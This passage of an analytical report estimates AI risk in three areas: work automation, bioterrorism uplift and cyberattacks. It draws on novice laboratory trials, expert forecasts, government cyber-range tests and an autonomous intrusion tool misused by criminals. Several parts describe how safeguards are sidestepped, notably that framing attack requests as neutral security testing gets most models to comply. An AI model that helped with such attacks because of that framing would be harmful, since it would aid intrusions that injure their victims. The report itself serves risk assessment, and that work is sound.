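A task's score is the lowest index among its activities. If AI can fully automate four of a task's five activities but the fifth could kill someone, the task scores 0, whereas an average would give 0.8. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by task importance. Only 4.4 percent of occupations score 0.6 or more, and just over half score below 0.3. Data scientists score highest, at 0.71.

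Gao and Huang assumed the caps rather than estimating them from what firms do. They describe the values as provisional until someone can calibrate them with insurance and settlement data. As a check, they raised the index for technically easy activities of severity 4 from 0.3 to 0.7 and loosened the rule for severity 3. The ranking of occupations hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.99, but this does not show whether 0.3 or 0.7 is closer to the truth. They first define the index as the chance of full automation within one to three years, then advise readers to treat it as a relative measure of vulnerability, which is the safer reading.

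No study has directly tested whether firms obey such a cap. The survey by Bick and colleagues offers partial, mixed evidence. Low use in prescribing and in evaluating patients fits the model. However, 38 percent of workers who test sites or materials for environmental hazards use AI for that task, about four times the share that the feasibility ratings predict, and half of those who research laws and precedents use it for that work. These uses don't violate the cap, which limits full automation but not assistance. They do show that a risk of serious error doesn't keep AI out of a task, and firms may let human checks become less thorough over time.

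The model does worse at the high end of the scale. Receptionists score 0.64, among the 15 highest occupations, because their mistakes do little harm, yet 92 percent of them report no use of AI. Fear of failure cannot be the main obstacle to their using it, unless employers worry about confidential records more than the scores allow for. The rule that one dangerous activity blocks a whole task is also doubtful. Li and colleagues let firms automate part of a visual task and leave the rest to people, and a pharmacy could do the same by having software prepare refills for a pharmacist to sign.

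### Will use rise to the theoretical level?

Anthropic predicts that observed use "will grow to cover" the theoretical level as capabilities, adoption and deployment advance. Survey evidence on learning gives this some support. Bick and colleagues estimate that when a worker's use of AI across other tasks rises by 10 percentage points, the chance that the worker uses it for a given task rises by 5 to 7 points. To separate learning from enthusiasm, they predicted each worker's use from how often other people use AI for the same tasks. This method assumes that enthusiasts are no more likely than others in their broad occupational group to have tasks suited to AI, which the researchers could not verify. If that assumption holds, use should deepen as people gain experience, although privacy rules could still prevent some uses.

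Critics reply that the theoretical level is too high. Gao and Huang argue that exposure ratings confuse what is technically feasible with what is commercially viable. The ratings measure exposure but not whether a task is attractive to automate, and in computer vision only 23 percent of exposed wages met that second test. Anthropic's own study cites an earlier warning that a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to offshoring. A decade later, most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth. For some tasks, however, the ratings are too low because they are based on older models. Bick and colleagues cite a finding that the same rating method gives notably different scores with newer models, so the level that use is expected to reach keeps changing.

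Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the best-known case for a slow approach in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, as technologies that transformed economies over decades. They divide technological change into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads, often with changes to organisations, laws and social norms. The first three stages correspond closely to the capability, availability and observed layers. Diffusion is broader than what any of the four layers measures, because it includes how firms reorganise around the technology.

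Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each stage has its own speed limit. Developers find a product's errors partly by deploying it, and they have to deploy it slowly where errors are dangerous. One of their examples is a hospital system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it. Organisations also change slowly. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned buildings and work around them, which took about 40 years. The essay also cites an earlier round of the survey by Bick and colleagues, in which about 40 percent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024 but AI assisted at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

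In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that professionals adopt chatbots on their own, without waiting for their institutions to redesign anything. Lee and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The people in their data wrote instructions for agents in ordinary language, without a purchasing department or a software project, and the researchers conclude that organisational change may hold back early adoption less than economists expect. This is good evidence against a slow start, but much weaker evidence about the later stages, because individuals who can write instructions for an agent still cannot redesign a hospital's approval process.

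The group's other reply is that if AI systems speed up AI research at the companies that build them, capability could rise very quickly inside a few laboratories, whatever happens in the rest of the economy. Surveys of ordinary workplaces cannot settle this point, because the argument does not depend on AI use spreading to those workplaces.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified, in *A Guide to Understanding AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that normal technologies can still have large and unpredictable social effects. Later that year, they and members of the AI Futures Project agreed in a joint statement that AI would behave as a normal technology until it could match people across cognitive work. They also agreed that systems able to do so would not be normal if they arrived and came into use within a few years. Their remaining dispute is over how soon such systems will arrive and how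 quickly people will deploy them.

The two views differ on how heavily workers will use the weaker systems that most workplaces have today. If Anthropic is right, Bick and colleagues should find many more tasks in which over half of workers use AI, and those workers should spend more hours using it. If diffusion is slow, the share of workers using AI for most tasks would stay near its present level for years, even as more people try AI.

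## Biological attacks: from laboratory help to the probability of an epidemic

No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, with or without AI, so analysts of biological terrorism have no equivalent of the surveys economists can use to study AI at work. They start from tests of what AI models know about biology, or of how much the models help a beginner in a laboratory, and rely on judgement for most of the remaining steps to an epidemic. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

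### Six parameters for a lone attacker

Luca Righetti of GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy, has made the most detailed public attempt to turn such tests into a probability. His paper *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) considers one threat model, in which one to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, make a virus and release it to cause an epidemic. He defines an epidemic as more than 10,000 deaths within three years. Because the model leaves out states, larger groups and agents that do not spread between people, such as anthrax, he suggests reading his estimates as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

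The model multiplies six parameters:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

Righetti estimates the first four separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else.

**A** is the number of people who could pay for the equipment, which he expects to cost between $10,000 and $100,000. He estimates about 150,000 people with biology doctorates, 20 million STEM graduates and 200 million others. This is one of the two best-supported parameters because there are statistics on degrees and wealth.

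**Laboratory success (L)** is the share of each group who could make a known virus in a working laboratory if nobody tried to stop them. Righetti puts it at 20 percent, 1 percent and 0.1 percent. When he wrote, he knew of no public experiment on how well novices do at such work, and the experts he interviewed disagreed strongly. The estimate also depends on how soon people give up. He assumes that of those willing to spend a month on the project, about a third would last three months and 8 percent would last a year. In a survey he used, the median respondent gave a STEM graduate a 0.8 percent chance of success after three months and a 7 percent chance after twelve. Most novices would therefore quit before they had much chance of success, so to raise L, AI would have to speed them up a great deal within the first three to six months.

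**Operational success (O)** means that an attacker, working outside a supervised laboratory, also obtains materials, avoids the police and releases the virus. Among people who could make a virus, Righetti estimates that 67 percent of doctorate holders and 26 percent of the other two groups would manage this. One of his sources is a database in which individuals succeeded in 10 of 48 recorded attempts to obtain a biological weapon. He set O somewhat higher than such records suggest, because someone who has succeeded in the laboratory is probably more capable than the average plotter.

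**R (radicalisation)** is the share of capable people who would spend at least a month in a given year trying to make a virus as a weapon. He uses 0.3 per million for doctorate holders, 0.03 per million for STEM graduates and 0.01 per million for others. There is very little evidence for these figures. One of his starting points is a review of past cases that found about two people in 30 years who might have chosen a contagious agent if they had been able to make one.

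Righetti puts escalation (E), the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic, at 20 percent. He multiplies three guesses: a 40 percent chance that at least one known virus would cause an epidemic, a 50 percent chance that the attacker picks the right one, and an 80 percent chance that it then spreads. The product is 16 percent, which he rounds up.

**D, deaths.** The average is 2.5 million, taken from the record of natural epidemics.

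For doctorate holders, the baseline calculation gives 150,000 × 0.20 × 0.67, or about 20,000 capable people. At a rate of 0.3 attacks per million people a year, they would carry out 0.006 attacks a year. The other two groups add about 0.002, so the total is roughly one attack every 120 years. One attack in five causes an epidemic, so the annual probability of an epidemic is 0.16 percent. Righetti reports a slightly lower figure, 0.15 percent, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 1.4 percent, because he runs a simulation that draws each parameter from a range. About three-quarters of the baseline risk comes from people with doctorates.

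### What happens if AI crosses two thresholds

Righetti then supposes that AI crosses two capability thresholds. It crosses the first if, in a randomised trial, it adds 10 percentage points to the share of STEM graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. It crosses the second if it helps graduates write an attack plan that a panel of security specialists rates 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in an earlier study.

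With both thresholds crossed, the annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.05 percent (range 0.15 to 12.75 percent). The table shows how his inputs change and how many attacks per year they imply.

| Group | People (A) | Laboratory success (L) | Operational success (O) | Attempts per million a year (R) | Attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology doctorates | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 67% | 0.3 (no change) | 0.006 → 0.012 |
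| STEM graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 26% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.002 → 0.034 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 26% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.001 → 0.010 |

The last column adds up to 0.057 attacks a year with AI, and a fifth of that is 1.1 percent, close to the simulated result. STEM graduates now account for 60 percent of the risk.

Readers who repeat the calculation in the executive summary can easily get a different answer. The summary gives O as 33 percent in the two larger groups, where the results tables have 26, and labels the row as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". Taken literally, the summary's numbers give 2.4 percent in the AI scenario, but a more detailed table shows that the values are success rates. Checking the baseline does not reveal the mistake, because the summary's numbers give about 0.17 percent on either reading. Righetti also writes that he raised the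 success rate for novices to 50 percent, but he did not use that value, which would have brought the AI scenario to about 2 percent.

Only part of the seven-fold rise follows from the thresholds. If L rises from 1 to 11 percent for STEM graduates and nothing else changes, the annual probability reaches about 0.5 percent. The rest of the rise comes from Righetti's judgement that AI able to help STEM graduates this much would also help the other two groups, and that twice as many novices would try once they heard that AI made success more likely. The second threshold has no numerical effect because he assumes that AI's help with planning offsets the lower average ability of the many new people who get through the laboratory stage.

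Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and he values the increase at about $100 billion. These figures are medians of the simulated results. Strictly, an expected loss is a mean, which would be higher because a few simulations contain very large epidemics. For example, multiplying 0.15 percent by 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 rather than 2,000.

The model already includes money, equipment, policing and current checks on DNA orders, so most of it belongs to the realised tier. It leaves out safeguards on the AI system, so in that respect the 1.05 percent is an inherent risk.

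Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, for their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1 percent in the baseline and 0.6 percent with AI. These look close to Righetti's estimates, but the reviewers had first read a draft with his reasoning, which may have pulled them towards his numbers. Individual answers varied so much that some reviewers' 90 percent ranges for the same parameter did not overlap. The web abstract of GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives only the reviewers' medians and presents them as Righetti's own conclusion, so citations of the abstract and the full text will give different numbers for the same work.

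### How much safeguards might remove

Several of Righetti's parameters draw on a larger survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, that asked about risk both with and without safeguards. In 2025, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent. That figure is not directly comparable to Righetti's 0.15 percent, because the survey used a higher death threshold but did not limit the cause to lone attackers.

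The estimate rose to 1.5 percent when respondents assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Most respondents did not expect AI to do this until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, then found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched such a team by April 2025.

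It doesn't follow that the risk is now 1.5 percent, because the respondents were judging a hypothetical that most of them thought was years away. Its early arrival might mean that AI is advancing faster than they believed, or that the test is a weaker sign of danger than they assumed. Some evidence supports the second reading. Hindustan Times reports that the latest models score between 55 and 61 percent on the test by themselves, while novices who use AI score only 28 percent. The novices evidently fail to get much of the information the models can provide.

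The survey's estimate with safeguards is for a different scenario, in which AI enables half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. The median expert put the annual risk in that scenario at 1.25 percent. The estimate fell to 0.4 percent if developers kept their leading models closed and protected them against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), and if the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk AI added.

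This survey is one of the few published sources in which the same people estimated the risk both with and without constraints. But the respondents were told to assume that the measures were in place, so the 0.4 percent figure is of little use for estimating the risk if some developers publish their models' weights, or if screening remains voluntary, as Righetti found it largely was when he wrote. The survey also applied both kinds of measure together, so the headline result does not show how much each contributes.

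### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of the parameter L, which had until then rested on opinion. The team, which included Righetti and was mostly from the non-profit Active Site, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on tasks that together model the making of a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training but no instructions. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

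The trial thus removed nearly every constraint except the novices' own ability. They needed no money, secrecy or criminal intent, and no filter blocked them. A gain in success under these conditions would measure uplift.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). This difference could easily be due to chance. With so few successes, the trial could measure AI's effect only roughly, as *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on testing whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, also points out. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a large drop in the success rate to more than a doubling.

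Righetti's first threshold requires a gain of 10 percentage points with AI. The trial's raw counts allow a rough comparison. A standard calculation gives a 95 percent interval for the difference between the groups of about 10 points worse to 7 points better with AI, which excludes a 10-point gain. But his threshold allows three months and concerns a different virus. A gain too small for the trial to detect could also matter a great deal in his model, where a rise of 1 point would double the number of capable STEM graduates.

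Other results were more favourable to AI. In one core task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. The researchers then combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI raises success at a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because they chose this analysis after the main one had found no significant effect, the estimate is better treated as a reason to run a larger trial than as a finding.

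Computer-based tests suggest much larger effects. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. An analyst who put that ratio directly into L would be treating success at answering questions as success in the laboratory.

### What forecasters expected and how they reacted

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report median forecasts of 12 percent success without AI and 27 percent with it. Virologists were the least accurate, at 30 and 40 percent, and superforecasters the most accurate, at 8 and 16 percent, although the groups are too small to show firmly who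 forecasts best.

Respondents to the two surveys made errors in opposite directions. In the earlier survey, most expected AI to match top virologists on a test years later than it did. In the later one, most expected AI to help novices in a laboratory much more than it did. An estimate of harm based on AI capabilities can contain both errors. Because they may partly cancel, the overall estimate can seem plausible even if its parts are wrong.

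The trial changed the respondents' view of the overall danger only slightly. Their median estimate for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. A small revision is defensible because the question covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and the models of 2028 will differ from those of 2025. But the respondents did not expect a quick improvement. They predicted a success rate with AI of 7 percent if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030.

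Parry and colleagues also asked what a more alarming trial result would imply. If 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, the median estimate of annual risk would rise to 0.7 percent. That 20-point gain would add 0.4 points to the risk, whereas in Righetti's model a 10-point gain comes with a 0.9-point increase. The estimates differ partly because the forecasters considered only outbreaks that were extremely costly or at least ten times as deadly as Righetti's minimum. Some of the difference probably also comes from follow-on effects that he added by judgement, such as more people attempting attacks.

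### Missing skill or wrong advice?

How far the null result applies to newer models depends on why the novices failed. They may have lacked tacit knowledge, which is skill that is hard to write down because it comes from practice. In that case, a better chatbot might not help much. The other explanation is that the 2025 models gave bad advice, in which case newer models could produce a different result.

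In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for the reason in the participants' notebooks and chat records. The researchers, from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, analysed one core task. Its first step was choosing materials and a method, which people could do entirely at a computer. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and by the original study's count 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 people completed the task, or 21 percent of the 56, which seemed to show that most people failed for lack of hands-on skill.

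According to the notebooks, however, many participants had requested several items, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 people used a wrong combination and four more used a wrong method. The other 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41 percent) did. So of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked and 17 had a sound one.

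Wrong plans were therefore the more common problem in this task, though more than half of those who chose the right plan still failed at the hands-on work. If all 60 had started from the right plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect answers in this task. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". But Hong and colleagues also found that participants struggled to get useful answers from the models, so not every wrong plan was the model's fault.

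Specialists disagree about how strong a barrier tacit knowledge is. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term lumps together basic techniques, which take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, and the judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. They accept that acquiring this judgement is a real obstacle but maintain that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic techniques. As evidence, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees that US institutions awarded in 2022 and the thousands of students who enter an annual engineering biology competition.

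Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, warns in the Hindustan Times article that making a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping. The article adds that people cannot learn from a textbook alone why an experiment failed and how to fix it. Righetti's interviewees were also divided. Some thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their own specialty, while others thought that most novices could succeed with online resources.

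The trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the people without AI mastered one of the core tasks within eight weeks, which supports the claim that beginners can learn individual techniques. But only about one in fifteen completed all three, even with a well-stocked laboratory and unlimited attempts. Jia and colleagues' examples are also mostly of students, who usually have teachers, while a lone attacker would not.

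### Newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes the study found, and that they handle badly written questions better. The researchers suggest that a new trial could find greater uplift. That is reasonable for the task they examined, where most failures began with a wrong plan. But correct advice at a computer shows only what the models can do, and the size of the gain in a laboratory remains unknown. The 5.2 percent figure measures one generation of models, so it is a poor basis for reassurance about the present one.

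No later randomised trial with laboratory work seems to have reported results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI developer Reflection, describes the nearest equivalent, a small exercise in which novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus on paper. Some used Reflection's Beam model and others used another model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material help. This is a strong conclusion to draw from a small sample that, by the company's own account, included a significant outlier. Comparing two models also does not show what either adds to an internet search. Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

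### What the absence of attacks can show

Sceptics can point out that the technology for making viruses has existed for years and that no terrorist has caused an epidemic with it. This is evidence, but much weaker than it sounds. Suppose the annual probability p has been constant for 30 years. The chance of seeing no event is (1 − p)³⁰, and the largest p that still gives a 5 percent chance of such a quiet period satisfies

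(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.095

After 30 years without an event, the 95 percent upper limit on the annual probability is nearly 10 percent. That is about 60 times Righetti's baseline of 0.15 percent and nine times his AI scenario of 1.05 percent. The chance of 30 years without an event is 96 percent under the baseline and 73 percent under the AI scenario, so the record is weak evidence for choosing between them. Lowering the upper limit to 1 percent would take about 300 years without an event.

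The historical record does rule out some extreme estimates. In the survey Righetti used, estimates of R for people with biology doctorates ran as high as 100 per million a year. With about 20,000 capable people, that would mean two attacks a year and an epidemic every two and a half years. The chance of going even a single decade without an epidemic would then be only about 2 percent. Righetti treated the survey's answers as an upper bound and gave more weight to past cases.

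Attempts are more common than epidemics and so could provide more evidence, but the records are incomplete. Plots that the police stop quietly, or that the plotters abandon, may never enter a database. For ricin, a plant poison, Righetti counted about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it. If attempts to make viruses go unrecorded to the same degree, R could be 30 times too low.

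The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, because terrorism comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West, for example, rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s. AI could also change the rate, and the years before capable models existed provide no evidence of their effect. If only the last three years are counted, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 63 percent a year.

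## Cyberattacks: from test scores to losses

Criminals and states break into computer networks every day, so analysts of cyber risk can compare their forecasts with recorded attacks. They can also test AI models on whole simulated attacks rather than on written questions. Scores on these tests rose very quickly in 2026. It is harder to establish how much these gains have increased losses from real attacks.

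### Two simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and taking control of the whole network requires a 32-step attack. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. A model being tested starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

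Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulated attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version did better a month later. By July, two more models could nearly complete the simulation, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

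AISI meanwhile built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted attack route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. But GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both did, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on its first attempt.

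| Model | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No completions, 16 of 32 steps on average | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 attempts, 22 steps on average | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Nearly complete | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Nearly complete | No completions |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | Every run that finished |
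| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 12 of 12 |

With ten attempts per model, small differences in score could easily be due to chance. A result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate from 7 to 65 percent, and 6 in 10 with a rate from 26 to 88 percent. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gave an earlier AISI figure of 2 in 10 for GPT-5.5. The Zero Energy results are much clearer because 12 successes in 12 attempts would be unlikely if the true rate were below about 78 percent.

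In long attacks, small gains in reliability at each step also produce large gains in the completion rate. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96.3 percent chance of success at each step to finish 3 times in 10, and 98.4 percent to finish 6 times in 10. In practice, models often stall at one particular step, so the completion rate can also jump when a new model gets past that step.

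### What the simulations leave out

The Last Ones has no security staff and no software that detects and blocks intruders, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has stronger controls, but The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) notes that it still had no human defence team. AISI also switched off the safeguards that make public versions of the models refuse to help with attacks. It calls the results a lower bound on what the models can do, but that bound does not apply to their success against a defended company.

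Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, makes the same distinction in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He warns against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

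Tests on real products suggest that the lack of defenders in test ranges matters. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several previously unknown flaws in widely used products. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group. On separate tasks that test evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 percent. GPT-6 Astra was therefore much better at breaking in but barely better at avoiding detection. A range without defenders tests only the ability to break in, so its scores probably overstate how much the danger to a closely monitored network has grown.

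### The case against cyber tests as measures of risk

Before these results, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argued in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that such tests cannot measure risk. A test identifies a hazard and gives some idea of how reliably a model could cause it, but it doesn't measure whether attackers would use the model or how much damage they would do with it.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, both researchers at the technology company Cisco, give two cautionary examples. The first is a 2013 paper on images that fool computer vision systems. It has more than 18,000 citations, yet the researchers know of no documented case of criminals using the mathematical methods in this literature to cause harm. The second is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal money or passwords. Studies had shown that language models write such messages well, but the FBI recorded no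 notable increase in phishing reports in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. An industry group recorded a sudden fall in phishing that year and attributed it to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. Criminals were apparently not limited by their ability to write emails, though the researchers acknowledge that slow adoption could also explain the figures.

The framework has three parts. Capability is the test result. Use by attackers depends on whether AI cuts their costs, lets them reach more targets, reduces the skill they need or helps them avoid detection. Impact depends on who the attackers are, whether AI makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it brings in new attackers.

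They applied the framework to attackers who ask a chatbot for technical help. They wrote 100 requests based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and worded them neutrally, as a real attacker might. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed to help with 90 to 99 percent of these. An older set of openly malicious requests had a compliance rate of only 8 to 34 percent, so tests of that kind can make refusals look far more protective than they are. Claude's answers were correct 55 percent of the time, GPT-4's 52 percent and Gemini's 33 percent.

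Lukošiūtė and Swanda call the risk moderate, although an analyst who looked only at those scores might call it high. They reason that a chatbot speeds up known techniques for people who already have some skill, but doesn't save them much or greatly increase the number of targets. This is sensible, but they assign no weights to the factors, so another analyst could accept every finding and reach a different verdict.

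### What survives of the argument after 2026

The conclusion about chatbots no longer describes the main danger. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had listed the developments that would change it, including open-source tools that automate parts of an attack. In July 2026 a developer published ARTEX, a program that uses a language model to run a network intrusion from a general goal given in ordinary language. The developer said it was for authorised security testing. In November, the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warned that attackers had been using it against organisations around the world since at least August.

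| Factor | Chatbots in 2025, according to Lukošiūtė and Swanda | ARTEX in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | No significant saving | Attackers mostly choose cheap models |
| Number of targets | No dramatic increase | Several complex operations at once |
| Skill | Some technical knowledge needed | Minimal expertise needed |
| Detection | No change | Noisy, but fast enough to finish before defenders respond |

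The entries on ARTEX come from the FBI alert and Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. Most of the factors that kept the 2025 verdict at "moderate" have changed, so the same assessment framework would now give a higher verdict.

Later evidence has supported the general argument more than the verdict. According to the FBI, attackers who run ARTEX mostly use Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, because they are capable enough, cheap and show no visible guardrails when the attacker describes the work as security testing. An analyst predicting this choice from test scores would have picked the wrong models, because the ones attackers use do not have the best scores. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that another DeepSeek model, V4-Pro, got less far in The Last Ones than Claude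 Sonnet 4.5, which was already behind the leading models.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also discuss the objection that broad testing gives early warning of threats nobody can yet predict, and the year's events support it. In April, AISI reported that a model could attack a weakly defended network without human help. By August, criminals had a tool that automated much of the same work with weaker models. A test can therefore be worth running for early warning even if it measures risk poorly.

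### From a benchmark score to an annual loss

Barrett, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI go further than a verbal rating and estimate losses in dollars. They built nine models of cyberattacks around the expected-harm formula introduced earlier, in six steps:

1. They define a scenario by its attacker, target and method. One concerns attackers in the middle of a five-level scale of skill and resources, who use ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) against small firms.
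2. They divide the attack into steps from the MITRE catalogue and keep only those where failure would end it.
3. They estimate every factor for attackers without AI, mostly from data older than 2024, and ask a specialist to check the values.
4. They match each factor to one of two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real flaws that companies had paid people to find.
5. Nine cybersecurity experts estimate each factor for attackers whose model can solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty, discuss their answers and then estimate again.
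6. A simulation combines the experts' ranges, as in Righetti's model of biological attacks.

The output is a distribution of annual losses, which gives the chance that losses exceed a given sum. The table below shows one pass through the calculation, with invented numbers, for a scenario like the ransomware one.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 300 |
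| Chance of getting in | 10% | 12% |
| Chance of gaining administrator rights | 40% | 60% |
| Chance of spreading to other machines | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of locking the files | 50% | 50% |
| Loss per successful attack | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected annual loss | $20 million | $54 million |

AI raises the loss by a factor of 2.7, of which 1.5 comes from more attempts and 1.8 from a higher chance of success. The researchers also calculate how much each step holds attackers back:

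share of the obstacle at step t = ln(pₜ) / Σ ln(p)

Here pₜ is the chance of passing step t after passing all the earlier ones, and the sum runs over every step. In the invented example, gaining administrator rights accounts for 20 percent of the obstacle without AI and 13 percent with it. The share for spreading to other machines rises from 15 to 17 percent, although the chance of passing that step stays the same, so it becomes the larger obstacle of the two. Barrett and colleagues found the same reversal in their ransomware scenario when they compared attackers without AI to attackers with the best models of late 2025. Such results could help a small firm decide what to protect first.

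The simulation matters because uncertainty does not cancel out when factors are multiplied. Suppose three factors could each be half or double their central value, with equal probability. Their product could then range from an eighth to eight times the central estimate, and its average would be 1.25³, or almost twice that estimate. In the ransomware scenario, the range of estimated losses was much wider for future models that could solve every benchmark task, because the experts had no experience of such models.

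Human experts estimated only this one scenario in full, which took eight weeks and cost $10,000. To cover more scenarios, the researchers tried replacing the experts with language models. The two sets of estimates agreed reasonably well on probabilities, but the language models gave more conservative figures for quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage.

### Should experts estimate the total directly?

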